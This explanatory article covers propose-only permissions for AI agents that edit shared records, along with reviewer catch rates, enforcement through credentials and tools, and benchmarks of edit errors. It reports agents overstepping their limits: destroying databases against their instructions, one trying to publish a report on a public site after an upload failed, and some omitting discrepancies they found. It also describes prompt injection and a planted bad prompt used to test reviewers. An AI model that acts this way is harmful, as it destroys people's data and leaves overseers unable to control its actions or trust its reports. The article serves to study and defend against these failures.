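# Propose-only permissions for AI agents that maintain shared records and knowledge bases

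## What is a propose-only permission?

A propose-only permission lets an AI agent read a body of text, code or data and submit changes to it, but a person, or sometimes another program, must accept each change before it takes effect. An agent is a program built on a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine, a text editor or a command line. It may maintain a wiki, a codebase, a ledger or a document that sets out what a group believes. Many people or programs read and rely on these shared records, so an error in one reaches people who had no part in making it.

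For example, an agent might maintain a company handbook that lets staff carry five unused days of annual leave into the next year. The agent finds a memo from the personnel department that raises the limit to ten, and drafts an edit changing "five" to "ten". But it has missed a line near the end of the memo saying that the new limit applies only to the Dublin office. The page does need to be updated for Dublin, but the agent's edit would make it wrong for staff at the head office in Leeds, whose limit is still five days.

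### The same edit under three arrangements

Under direct write, the agent's edit takes effect at once, without approval. Every employee who opens the page now reads "ten", and so does any program that uses the handbook, such as a chatbot that answers questions about leave. An employee in Leeds saves up eight days and loses three of them in January. Nobody is assigned to check the edit, so the error lasts until someone happens to notice it, which might be that afternoon or at the end of the year. Direct write is still useful for jobs like a formatting sweep, for which Revise's *Tracked changes*, part of the documentation for a document editor with a built-in agent, describes a "direct mode". It advises developers to reserve this mode for changes that the user has already approved.

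Write-then-revert also puts the edit into effect at once, but somebody checks it later and undoes it if it is bad. Suppose the personnel manager reviews the week's handbook changes every Friday, and the agent makes its edit on a Tuesday. The same readers see the wrong limit as under direct write, for three days if the manager notices the mistake on Friday and for longer if not. Reverting the page on Friday doesn't help an employee who read it on Wednesday and made plans. In software, the Apache Software Foundation's *ASF Glossary* calls this policy Commit-Then-Review: developers change the code at will but must remove a change if a colleague later vetoes it. According to the glossary, the policy "may let more bugs through in daily practice" than its opposite, Review-Then-Commit. Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*,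 call the same arrangement on websites postpublication moderation, and point out that the damage is "always visible—even if only briefly".

With a propose-only permission, the agent submits a proposal, which is a specific change shown against the current version. A reviewer, who may be a person or a program, accepts or rejects it. Here the reviewer is the personnel manager, and the page still reads "five" until the manager decides. If the manager opens the memo, finds the line about Dublin and corrects the edit, readers of the page never see the error.

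The delay also affects readers. Staff in Dublin go on reading "five", which is now wrong for them, until the manager reviews the proposal. So while a propose-only permission reduces exposure to new errors, it leaves old ones in place for longer. And if the manager clicks "Accept" without opening the memo, the mistake still reaches Leeds, a few hours later than it would have under direct write and with the manager's approval.

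Revise's *Reviewing AI Changes* illustrates what such a reviewer sees. The agent's new wording appears in green, and nothing in the document changes until somebody accepts it. By default, the editor hides the text the agent replaced. The manager would see a green "ten" and have to click on it or switch on a before-and-after view to learn that it used to be "five". An "Accept All" button is above the chat box.

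Organisations can combine these arrangements. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop knowledge base updates*, a tutorial for developers, builds an agent that waits for a person's approval before every save and can also undo a mistaken save. A single setting can switch between arrangements. Tiptap's *Review AI-generated changes*, a guide to a toolkit for building text editors, describes an option that controls whether the agent stops for review. Software can also enforce a propose-only permission, rather than relying on the agent to follow an instruction. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes this kind of limit in npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, where maintainers can restrict an automated workflow to staging new versions for a maintainer to approve.

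### Approval rate and catch rate

How much a propose-only permission protects readers depends on the reviewers' catch rate, the share of bad proposals they reject or correct. Few organisations know their catch rate. They can easily measure the approval rate, the share of all proposals that reviewers accept, because the software can log every click. The two rates are easy to confuse but can differ widely, as an invented example shows. The handbook agent submits 100 edits, of which 95 are good and 5 are bad, and four reviewers deal with them.

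| Reviewer | Accepts, of 95 good | Accepts, of 5 bad | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every edit and judges each one correctly | 95 | 0 | 95% | 100% |
| Skims, catches two bad edits and rejects three good ones by mistake | 92 | 3 | 95% | 40% |
| Reads nothing, and turns away five edits because they look long | 90 | 5 | 95% | 0% |
| Reads nothing and accepts everything | 95 | 5 | 100% | 0% |

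An approval rate of 95% is therefore consistent with perfect review, poor review or no review. The reviewer who rejected five long edits could have caught a bad one by luck, but someone who rejects five of the hundred edits at random will miss all five bad ones about 77% of the time.

The arithmetic behind the table is short. Let *b* be the share of proposals that are bad, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of good proposals that reviewers reject, and count a correction as a rejection. The share of all proposals that reviewers reject is then

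*r* = *bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*.

An organisation that looks only at its approval rate knows only *r*, the rejection rate. Even if it also knew that 5% of proposals were bad, a 5% rejection rate would be consistent with any catch rate *c* from 0 to 1, depending on *f*, the share of good proposals rejected. Knowing *b*, the share of proposals that are bad, does limit the possible catch rate, since *c* cannot exceed *r*/*b*. If 5% of proposals are bad and reviewers accept 99% of all proposals, they have caught at most one in five of the bad ones.

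Rubber-stamping means approving proposals without the inspection that an approval implies. A high approval rate is not enough to show it, because even a very careful reviewer would approve most proposals from an agent that rarely makes mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex, but grants that most of the requests probably concern safe, routine commands, in which case 97% might be about right. An earlier engineering post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, calls the suspected mechanism "approval fatigue", meaning that people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention to what they approve.

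Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which proposals were bad. The cleanest way is to plant deliberate errors among the proposals and count how many the reviewers stop. The alternative is to go back over accepted changes months later, which finds only the errors that somebody eventually noticed.

### Approving a change and approving an action

Those 97% of approvals were responses to permission prompts, in which an agent stops mid-task and asks whether it may run a particular command or modify a particular file. These prompts are different from proposals in the sense used so far. People often use the phrase "human in the loop" for both, but they protect against different things.

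To produce its one-word edit, the handbook agent might search the company's mail archive, open the memo, run a script that lists every page mentioning leave, and save a draft. If the manager has to approve each action, that means four prompts. All four actions are harmless, so the manager could consider each one carefully and rightly approve it. The limit would still be wrong, because the agent misread the memo and that mistake doesn't appear in any of the commands.

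An agent that may only propose changes to a handbook can still do harm elsewhere while it prepares the proposal. Anthropic describes a case inside the company in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt. If it had succeeded, a reviewer looking only at the finished work would have had no reason to suspect anything.

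The two kinds of approval also require different kinds of attention. Permission prompts interrupt other work, dozens or hundreds of times a day according to Anthropic, and each shows a small step with little sign of where it leads. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses these prompts. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole piece of work. This suggests that people engage more with a unit of work they can understand. The evidence is weaker for finished changes, because a plan describes work the agent has not yet done, and a user may reject a sound plan because they want something else.

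Some companies no longer have a person approve each command an agent runs, but a person still reviews the result. In Claude Code's auto mode, the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans since August 2026, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) checks each action in place of the user. At Adobe, an agent running in this mode builds and verifies pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers review the finished pull requests. At the vehicle company Nuro, agents work on research code overnight and return pull requests by morning. Approving an action and approving the result are the same only when the action is the write itself, as with Cloudflare's agent, which pauses at the moment of saving.

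### Older versions of the idea, and what agents change

Software developers know this arrangement as the pull request. GitHub's *About pull requests* defines it as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch, a separate line of work, into another. Each pull request has a page that shows the line-by-line differences, automated test results and reviewers' comments before the changes are merged. GitHub's original announcement, *Oh yeah, there's pull requests now*, presents the feature more modestly, as a way to tell other people that you have code they should pull into their own copy. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) lists five functions that pull requests have since taken on: integrating changes, reviewing them, recording the reasons for them, recording who is responsible for them, and letting people without write access contribute. An agent with a propose-only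 permission is in the same position as those contributors without write access.

Several language editions of Wikipedia similarly hold back newcomers' edits. Tran and colleagues explain that the FlaggedRevs system shows readers the latest version that a trusted user has vetted, even when a newer one exists. Registered editors become trusted automatically once they pass thresholds that each community sets. Banks use a second signature in a similar way, with one employee entering a transaction and another authorising it. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Article (2): Internal Control Framework* requires banks to have such checks, and lists double signatures and dual control of assets under the "four-eyes" principle.

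In each of these settings, a person had to make a change before someone else checked it, and the work of making changes kept the queue short. Agents remove that limit. The handbook agent could read every page overnight and have 200 proposals waiting by morning, which would take the manager ten hours to check at three minutes each. When the maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, tightened their rules, they wrote that programming with agents had "eliminated the natural effort-based backpressure that previously limited low-effort contributions". Agents opened 17 million pull requests on GitHub in March 2026, according to the notes to an interview with the company's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, on the podcast AI & I. Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 documents on the future of pull requests and found the complaint that reviewers cannot keep up in 35 of them, more than any other problem.

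*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests from one mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. The company had told its engineers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer about doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

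A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it closely. The company also did not have to undo a larger share of its changes than before, although He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects. Their figures do show that the extra proposals mostly received automated review and approvals without comment. Some open-source projects have responded by restricting proposals. Ghostty automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer has not vouched for, and GitHub now lets projects cap the number of open pull requests from people without write access, or turn pull requests off altogether.

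## How is the limit enforced?

To be enforceable, a propose-only limit has to be set in the agent's credentials, which are the passwords, keys and access tokens that other software checks before carrying out a request. If the handbook agent is told to "only suggest changes" but signs in with an account that can edit pages, it can still edit them, and the limit depends on the agent following its instructions.

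In April 2026 an agent at PocketOS, a company that makes rental-management software, deleted the company's live database and its backups. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless somebody explicitly asked for them. According to Techzine, the agent was working in a test environment, ran into a problem with credentials, and used an access token that had a limited purpose but gave broad permissions on the company's cloud platform. If the token's permissions had been limited to its purpose, the platform would have refused the deletion regardless of how the agent interpreted its instructions.

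The program that runs the model can also enforce limits. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, instructions influence what Claude tries to do, but Claude Code enforces the permission rules and can hide a tool from the model. Such rules have to cover every route to the record. A University of Vermont guide notes that Claude Code can reach a file through its built-in file tools or through shell commands, and that a control on one route does not automatically cover the other.

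*HITL Proposals*, part of the documentation for Pimcore, a platform for managing product data and web content, describes a limit set by which tools an agent receives. ("HITL" stands for "human in the loop".) Pimcore puts the tools that propose changes in one group and the tools that write directly in another, so an agent with only the first group cannot write without approval. The proposal group used to include a tool that created new records directly, which let an agent skip approval when it created a record, but Pimcore has since moved that tool.

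### One change from draft to undo

Suppose the company keeps its handbook as text files on GitHub and runs the handbook agent through Agentic Workflows, GitHub's system for running agents as automated jobs. The agent can read the handbook but cannot change it. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a design that assumes an agent will try to write where it shouldn't, partly because text in a web page or memo can trick it into doing so, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent therefore runs in an isolated environment behind a firewall and holds no secrets. Even the key to its language model stays in a separate program, which passes the agent's requests to the model.

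The agent changes "five" to "ten" in its own copy of the page. It then records a request to open a pull request in an output file. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, the system exports the edit as a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and the lines to add. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, keeps its drafts on GitHub instead. GitHub's *Application card* says it can push changes to a single branch, but never directly to the default branch, which normally holds the version everyone uses.

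Once the handbook agent has stopped, other programs check its request. They confirm that the workflow allows this kind of request, remove secrets and unwanted links, and enforce limits on quantity. By default, a run can open one pull request, which can change at most 100 files. GitHub limits the number of pull requests because a misbehaving agent could otherwise overwhelm maintainers with pointless proposals. An AI model can also screen the request for signs of tampering, as GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes. For program code, GitHub runs automatic scans for security flaws and leaked secrets. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) reports that these scans were extended from Copilot to agents such as Claude and Codex. But none of these checks would stop the mistake in the handbook, because finding it requires comparing the word "ten" with the memo.

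A second job, which has write permission, applies the patch to a new branch and opens the pull request. The personnel manager can then compare the old line with the new one.

Branch protection makes the manager's decision binding. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that if an administrator requires reviews, changes can reach the protected branch only through a pull request that enough people with write access have approved. By default, these rules don't apply to administrators, so the company has to keep the agent off any administrator's account or turn off that exemption. Once the manager approves, a person with write access merges the pull request, or GitHub merges it automatically if the company has chosen that setting.

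An agent's edits can take effect without human review even if the agent has no write credential. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* warns that, depending on the configuration, the second job may publish content or merge pull requests automatically. Keeping the credential in that job restricts the kinds of change an agent can cause, but someone still has to judge whether a particular change is right.

If an employee in Leeds later questions the limit, a log helps explain where it came from. Agentic Workflows records the agent's network traffic, model requests and tool use. Copilot cloud agent signs each change, lists the person who started the task as a co-author, and links to the full session log. With a log like that, the manager could check which memo the agent had opened.

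Undoing the edit is easy here, because GitHub keeps the old version and the manager can restore it with another change. Other systems offer less. In Cloudflare's tutorial, the undo function deletes the document the agent added, which works because the agent's only writing tool saves new documents. Wazuh's *Changes and approvals* covers Vesper, an agent that runs commands on servers with Wazuh's security software. Vesper offers no undo for a command that failed or timed out, since the command may have taken partial effect, and tells the administrator to check the server first. Pimcore cannot reverse some changes to the structure of its data. If one step of such a change fails after others have succeeded, Pimcore lists what took effect and what did not.

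### How other products set the limit

GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes three modes that administrators can choose from for each tool an agent might use. "Always Allow" runs the tool without asking, "Always Ask" pauses until the user approves or rejects the action, and "Always Deny" hides the tool from the agent. A project can tighten its group's rules but cannot loosen them. If a persistent error prevents the software from determining which rules apply, the agent gets no tools.

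The feature is still in beta, and its documentation is inconsistent about tools that nobody has configured. According to a table of defaults, writing and deleting require approval, but according to a later passage, unconfigured tools run without it. An administrator who wants approval should therefore set it explicitly. GitLab's approval card also shows only the tool's name and a description of the action, which makes it closer to a permission prompt than to a proposal. From a description such as "update the leave page", the manager would not know that "five" is about to become "ten".

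Cloudflare's agent pauses at a more useful point, just before it saves a document. The model writes a short program that searches the knowledge base and, if it finds nothing on the subject, saves a new document. The search runs immediately, but when the program reaches the save, Cloudflare's software stores the request, including the document's full text, and pauses the program. After approval, the software replays the program using the recorded search results and saves the document.

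The tutorial doesn't set up a separate account for the approver, though. Its sample script asks the agent for a document, waits 20 seconds and then approves the first save in the queue. This demonstrates the mechanism, but a company using it for a real knowledge base would have to allow only a reviewer's account to approve saves.

Like Revise, suggestion mode in document editors holds changes until someone accepts them, but it limits an agent only if the agent's account lacks editing rights. In Google Docs, a person with commenting rights can suggest changes but not accept them, while a person with editing rights can switch from suggesting to editing in a menu. Similarly, the Tiptap option that makes an agent stop for review limits the agent only if the agent cannot change that setting.

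### What the limit requires

An approval should apply to exactly the content the reviewer saw. Otherwise the manager could approve one edit and the staff could read another. GitHub can record the proposed differences when a reviewer approves them and cancel the approval if they later change. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* recommends this setting because without it, faulty or insecure code added after the review could reach the main branch. GitHub leaves the setting optional. For pull requests with many reviewers, GitHub suggests keeping earlier approvals but requiring someone other than the author of the latest changes to approve those changes.

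Pimcore ties approval to content differently, by storing the proposal in a database when the agent submits it and giving the model only an identification number. The reviewer sees the stored version, and Pimcore applies that same version after approval. According to the documentation, Pimcore does this because language models sometimes drop or invent fields when they copy complicated data. Vesper also ties approval to the server where a change happens, so an administrator approves a command for one named server only.

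Proposals also go out of date. Suppose, while the agent's edit is waiting, a colleague adds a sentence further down the page confirming that staff in Leeds can carry over five days. The two edits affect different lines, so GitHub can combine them without reporting a conflict, and the page then contradicts itself. If the edits overlap, Agentic Workflows bases the pull request on the older version and leaves a person to resolve the conflict.

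A system should therefore check a proposal again if the record has changed since the agent drafted it. Before writing, Pimcore compares modification dates and checks that the approver still has permission to make the change. GitHub can require a branch to include the latest version before merging, or place pull requests in a queue and test each one together with those ahead of it. These tests can catch code that stops working, but they would probably miss two contradictory sentences about annual leave, so the manager has to look at the page again.

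Rechecking the page doesn't help if only the evidence has changed. The personnel department might withdraw its memo while the proposal is in the queue, and the page would look the same. An expiry date at least prevents someone from approving the edit months later. Agentic Workflows can close a pull request automatically after a set period, such as 14 days.

The proposer should not be able to approve the proposal. GitHub extends this rule to the person who gave the agent its task, whose approval doesn't count towards the number a repository requires, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. Otherwise, one person could request a change and also act as its independent reviewer. GitLab's *Merge request approval settings* describes similar controls that can stop a proposal's author and anyone who has added changes to it from approving it.

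When an agent works in a chat with a user, Pimcore instead lets that user alone decide whether to accept the proposal. This stops the agent from approving its own work, but if the user misread the memo before asking for the edit, no second person can catch the mistake. For an agent that runs unattended under its own account, Pimcore assigns the decision to designated people and never lets that account apply its own proposals.

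Unrelated changes need separate proposals. If the agent combined the new leave limit with 40 spelling corrections, the manager would have to accept or reject all 41 together, and could easily miss the one that affects people's holidays. Agentic Workflows gives each pull request its own branch and patch, so a reviewer can reject one without losing the others. In Pimcore, a reviewer can select individual proposals from a batch.

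Splitting changes too finely also causes problems. If three pages mention the leave limit, approving the edit to only one would make the handbook inconsistent, so the three edits belong in one proposal. Pimcore lets an agent group related changes for a single decision, but it keeps changes to the data's structure separate from changes to the records that use it, because a record can't use a new structure until that structure exists.

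The agent must also be unable to change the rules that limit it, or the limit would again depend on the agent's good behaviour. By default, Agentic Workflows rejects any patch that alters workflow settings, the list of required reviewers or the files that contain instructions for agents. It also protects a project's README file, because agents often load it as background. An administrator can allow such changes, or have the system turn them into a request for a person to apply by hand. GitLab can prevent people from editing the approval rules within a proposal. In Wazuh, the software rather than the agent classifies which of the agent's commands are read-only.

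Finally, a proposal can have effects before anyone approves it, because other programs may already be reading it. If the company's leave chatbot searched open pull requests as well as the handbook, then while the manager was still deciding, it could tell staff in Leeds that they may carry over ten days. With program code, automated jobs may run the proposed version. By default, GitHub doesn't run these jobs on Copilot's changes until somebody with write access approves the run. The Copilot settings page on GitHub warns that skipping this step may let unreviewed code gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

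Other agents should therefore not treat a pending proposal as part of the record. Cloudflare's tutorial meets this requirement by adding a document to the searchable knowledge base only after approval. Pimcore shows a proposal made in a chat only to the user in that chat, and hides it even from administrators. Open-source projects usually discuss proposals in public, so they can't hide them. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated repository maintenance, instead describes a filter that keeps untrusted content out of an agent's context, the text given to the model as it works.

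## What goes wrong when agents write directly?

An agent that writes directly to a record can wipe a database, which people notice within minutes, or change a single figure, which may go unnoticed for months. News reports mostly cover the wiped databases. The fullest measurement of the less noticeable errors comes from DELEGATE-52, a test that Laban, Schnabel and Neville of Microsoft Research published in April 2026 in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. It measures how well a document's content holds up over a long series of edits by a language model.

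### Edits that should cancel out

Errors can appear anywhere in a long document, and checking every edited version by hand would take an expert in each subject. DELEGATE-52 avoids this by pairing each edit with one that should reverse it. In one task, a model receives the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit, and splits it into separate files by expense category. In a new session, with no memory of the original, the model must merge the files back into one ledger in date order. A model that made no mistakes would return the original ledger, so any missing payment or changed amount is an error the model introduced during the split or the merge.

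Laban and colleagues built 310 of these exercises across 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), five to ten pairs of edits, and some related documents that the model doesn't need. They ran 19 models through ten pairs in a row (20 interactions) without correcting any mistakes along the way.

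After each pair, a program written for that field compares the returned document with the original. For a recipe, the ingredients make up 40% of the result, the steps 40% and the tips 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the result sharply, while writing 200 g as 0.2 kg has no effect. The reconstruction score after *k* interactions is

RS@*k* = sim(*s*, *s*′),

where *s* is the original document, *s*′ is the version that comes back after *k*/2 pairs of edits, and sim is the comparison for that field. The table gives average scores out of 100 for the three best models and for GPT-4o, an older one. The last column gives the share of runs in which a single pair of edits cost the document at least 10 points.

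| Model (tested by April 2026) | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a drop of 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

Across all 19 models, documents lost half their score on average. Early scores did not reliably predict final scores. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91 after two interactions but ended at 48 and 64, respectively.

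In most runs, the document deteriorated in sudden drops rather than the slow, steady decline seen in the averages. The models returned it almost intact in some rounds, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in one pair of edits. These large drops account for about 80% of all the damage. The best models had fewer of them, and had them later, but were no better at avoiding small errors. A week of clean edits is therefore only weak evidence about how an agent will do the next week. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly left it in place but made it wrong, which readers are probably less likely to notice than a gap.

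Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models finishing with a score of at least 98, the level at which Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better with code and with repetitive, highly structured documents than with ordinary prose. An agent that rarely damages a company's code may therefore still damage its handbook or ledger.

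GPT-5.4 did worse with longer documents, finishing at 91.4 with documents of about 1,000 tokens and at 59.9 with documents of 10,000. Removing the documents it didn't need raised its final score in the main test from 71.5 to 77.8. Both results suggest giving an agent one page at a time, with only the sources relevant to that page.

The scores probably overstate the risk of a small correction. DELEGATE-52's tasks are demanding, and models did more damage when they had to split, merge or sort a whole document into categories than when they made local changes to the text. Changing "five" to "ten" on a leave page is a local change. The test also leaves out the checks a company might add. Microsoft Research's follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes it as a stress test of work with little human checking between steps, and notes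 that it does not measure whether the model completed the task or satisfied the user. It adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and field-specific tools.

### Newer models and better tools

All these scores predate GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, and nobody appears to have published DELEGATE-52 results for models released since April 2026. Newer models probably score higher, since scores rose from 14.7 to 71.5 between the tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, which were released 16 months apart.

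Giving models editing tools did not help in a test by Laban and colleagues, though better tools might. In the main experiment, the models wrote out each file in full, so they could damage any line. The researchers also gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, which let them change only the lines that needed it. Scores fell by about 3 points for GPT-5.4 and 6 on average. The models mostly kept writing out whole files, and the tools gave them more text to read. However, the researchers describe their harness, the software that supplies a model with tools and handles its output, as basic.

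More specialised harnesses have done better. *PatchWrite* (2026) describes a system for AI-drafted manuscripts that confines each change to a few lines and accepts it only if the manuscript still compiles and the new text passes a check against the evidence. In a stress test of 192 repairs known to be correct, the system scored 1.00 for leaving the rest of the manuscript intact, while rewriting the whole section scored 0.00. When a language model wrote the repairs, about 15% of those that passed the automatic checks still failed a strict test of whether they had fixed the fault.

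*A Strong Harness Narrows the Model Gap* (October 2026) reports a similar gain in converting legislative bills to XML, a structured file format. With the least support, between 19% and 52% of the documents scored below 0.70 out of 1, depending on the model, compared with 4% with the full pipeline. But an intermediate version of the harness reduced a bill of about 302,000 characters to roughly 4,700, and such failures recurred when the researchers repeated the runs.

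*The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) provides the closest evidence on current agents working on ordinary office files. Its benchmark, OfficeEditBench, has 170 tasks in which an agent must update spreadsheets, slides or documents and leave everything else unchanged. Wu and Wu tested three products and froze the results on 26 September 2026. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6 Sol, passed 42 of 50 easy tasks and 44 of 70 medium ones. None of the three products passed any of the 50 hard tasks, which involve changes across a spreadsheet, a slide deck and a document.

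A pass requires every check to succeed, and some of the failures are minor. On the easy tasks, Codex made all the requested edits, and its eight failures all occurred because a hidden worksheet had become visible. On the hard tasks, Codex delivered 49 working sets of files, and all of them failed a check that the rest of the document's text was unchanged. This may partly reflect the strictness of the check. Wu and Wu acknowledge that exact comparisons can reject acceptable alternatives, and they have not yet had independent people judge the files. But on every hard task, Codex also missed at least one requirement for the content it was supposed to change, so it would have passed none of them even without the checks on the rest of the file. Its average score on the hard tasks was 51 out of 100.

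### Closing a company's books

Bookkeeping is a harder test of repeated edits because each month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances, so an error in March is still in the ledger in April unless somebody finds it. In July 2025 Penrose, a group of AI researchers in New York, published AccountingBench, in which agents closed a real company's books month after month. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* reports that the test used a year of the company's data and that the models failed. Those models are now well over a year old, and Penrose does not seem to have published a newer run.

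Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* describes APEX-Accounting, a more recent test from July 2026 with 100 tasks set in ten simulated companies. The best agent scored 71.5%. According to Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, faulty reasoning was the main cause of most failures by the top three models, including 79% of those by Claude Fable 5 and 75% of those by GPT-5.6 Sol. A model might find a discrepancy early in a task, then omit it from the final journal entry or contradict it there. Each simulated company is frozen at the end of one month, so the benchmark doesn't measure how such an entry would affect the next month.

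*APEX-Accounting* (2026) compares eight models under two harnesses and finds that switching harnesses produced an average gain of only 1.2 percentage points, most of it from a single model. The harnesses that helped with manuscripts and bills each handled one narrow kind of document. To get the same benefit, a company would probably have to build checks for its own ledger, such as requiring every payment to match a line in the bank statement.

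### Deleted data

The best-documented case of an agent destroying live data is the deletion at PocketOS. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* identifies the agent as Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single request to the company's cloud provider, Railway, deleted the backups along with the database. The outage lasted 30 hours, and PocketOS eventually recovered the data. Most of the public account comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, and parts of it rely on the agent's explanation of its actions, which may be inaccurate.

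Later cases are less well documented. In July 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, 2026) reported that a developer's agent, running Claude Opus 5, mistook a live database for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data. In October, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reported that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, the agent had access to the production server, and the deletion erased months of work.

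Cases like these show the damage an agent with broad write access can do, but not how often it happens. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from Cyera, which sells security software, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. The count can't give a failure rate because nobody knows how many agents did similar work over the same period without trouble.

When an agent can write directly, backups it cannot reach would still limit the harm from a deletion. They are less useful against a wrong figure, because someone has to notice the error before restoring the old version, and by then the backups may contain it too.

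### How one error becomes several

Suppose the handbook agent has direct write access and changes everyone's leave limit to ten days. A week later, somebody asks it to write a guide for new employees, and it copies the limit from the leave page. The payroll system imports the same number. When an employee in Leeds complains, the personnel manager restores the old page, but the guide and the payroll system still have the wrong limit.

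The agent can also mistake its own error for evidence. If the manager asks it to check the new guide against the handbook, the two agree, and nothing in the text shows that both numbers came from one misread memo. Similarly, each session in DELEGATE-52 starts from the documents alone, so a model that receives a recipe with 800 g of butter has little reason to suspect that it used to be 200 g. In a document that records beliefs, the wording can also change gradually, until something the group once thought likely reads as fact.

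A simplified calculation shows when errors pile up. Let *m* be the number of new errors an agent makes each week, *q* the average number of further errors that each existing error causes in a week, and *d* the share of existing errors that people find and fix in a week. If the record contains *E* errors this week, next week it will contain

*E*(1 + *q* − *d*) + *m*.

If people fix errors faster than the errors spread (*d* > *q*), the total settles at *m*/(*d* − *q*). With two new errors a week (*m* = 2), *q* at 0.1 and *d* at 0.2, the handbook settles at 20 errors. If *q* is equal to or greater than *d*, the total keeps growing.

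A propose-only permission reduces *m*, the number of new errors that reach the record. Suppose reviewers catch three quarters of these but miss errors copied from the handbook, because those match what it already says. The handbook then settles at 5 errors instead of 20. But if errors spread faster than people fix them, reviewing proposals only slows the growth in errors, and someone also has to look for the old ones.

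These numbers are invented, and DELEGATE-52 only partly supports the pattern they show. Damage accumulated for as long as the researchers continued the test, and GPT-5.4's score had fallen to 58.7 after 100 interactions. But the damage accumulated more and more slowly. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had kept losing 3.2% of its remaining score with every pair of edits, as it did with the first, it would have finished at about 72 rather than 80.9. No other page or program was copying from the test documents, so the results don't show how fast errors would spread through an organisation's own records.

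### Errors that a proposal doesn't reveal

A reviewer who reads each proposal carefully could stop many of these errors. Two examples from Wu and Wu, both involving an agent called WorkBuddy, show the limits of that protection. In one, the agent had to change a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance. It made the change but also deleted the condition that the invoice must comply with the rules. A reviewer could see that deletion in a proposal.

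In the other example, a report had a new rule that a flight counts as delayed if it is at least 15 minutes late, but its summary and timeline still listed a flight that was 15 minutes late as on time. A proposal shows the lines an agent wants to change, and this mistake was in lines the agent had left alone. To find it, a reviewer would have to read the rest of the report or search it for everything that depends on the rule.

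The accounting failures pose a similar problem. If an agent finds a discrepancy but leaves it out of the journal entry, the reviewer sees only a tidy entry. Asking the agent to list what it found and decided not to act on would give the reviewer something to check, although that list could also be incomplete. If an agent never opens the personnel department's memo, it submits no proposal, so the leave page goes out of date and the manager has nothing in the queue to show that it needs updating.

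Review can even introduce an error. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) finds that agents often damage their correct work when somebody wrongly tells them it contains a mistake. The amount of damage depends partly on the harness. Grok 4.5 did more damage under each of three other harnesses than under Claude Code. Suppose the handbook agent proposes a correct edit for Dublin and the manager, misremembering the memo, sends it back as wrong. The agent may then propose a wrong edit, which the manager has little reason to question because they asked for the change.

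## Do reviewers notice a planted bad change?

In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers worked on programming tasks with an agent, and each received one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it.

Anthropic hired the testers through a research company. They worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one ordinary prompt with the dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it. Because the researchers knew which prompt was bad, they could calculate a catch rate, which can't be calculated from the 97% approval rate in everyday use of Claude Code.

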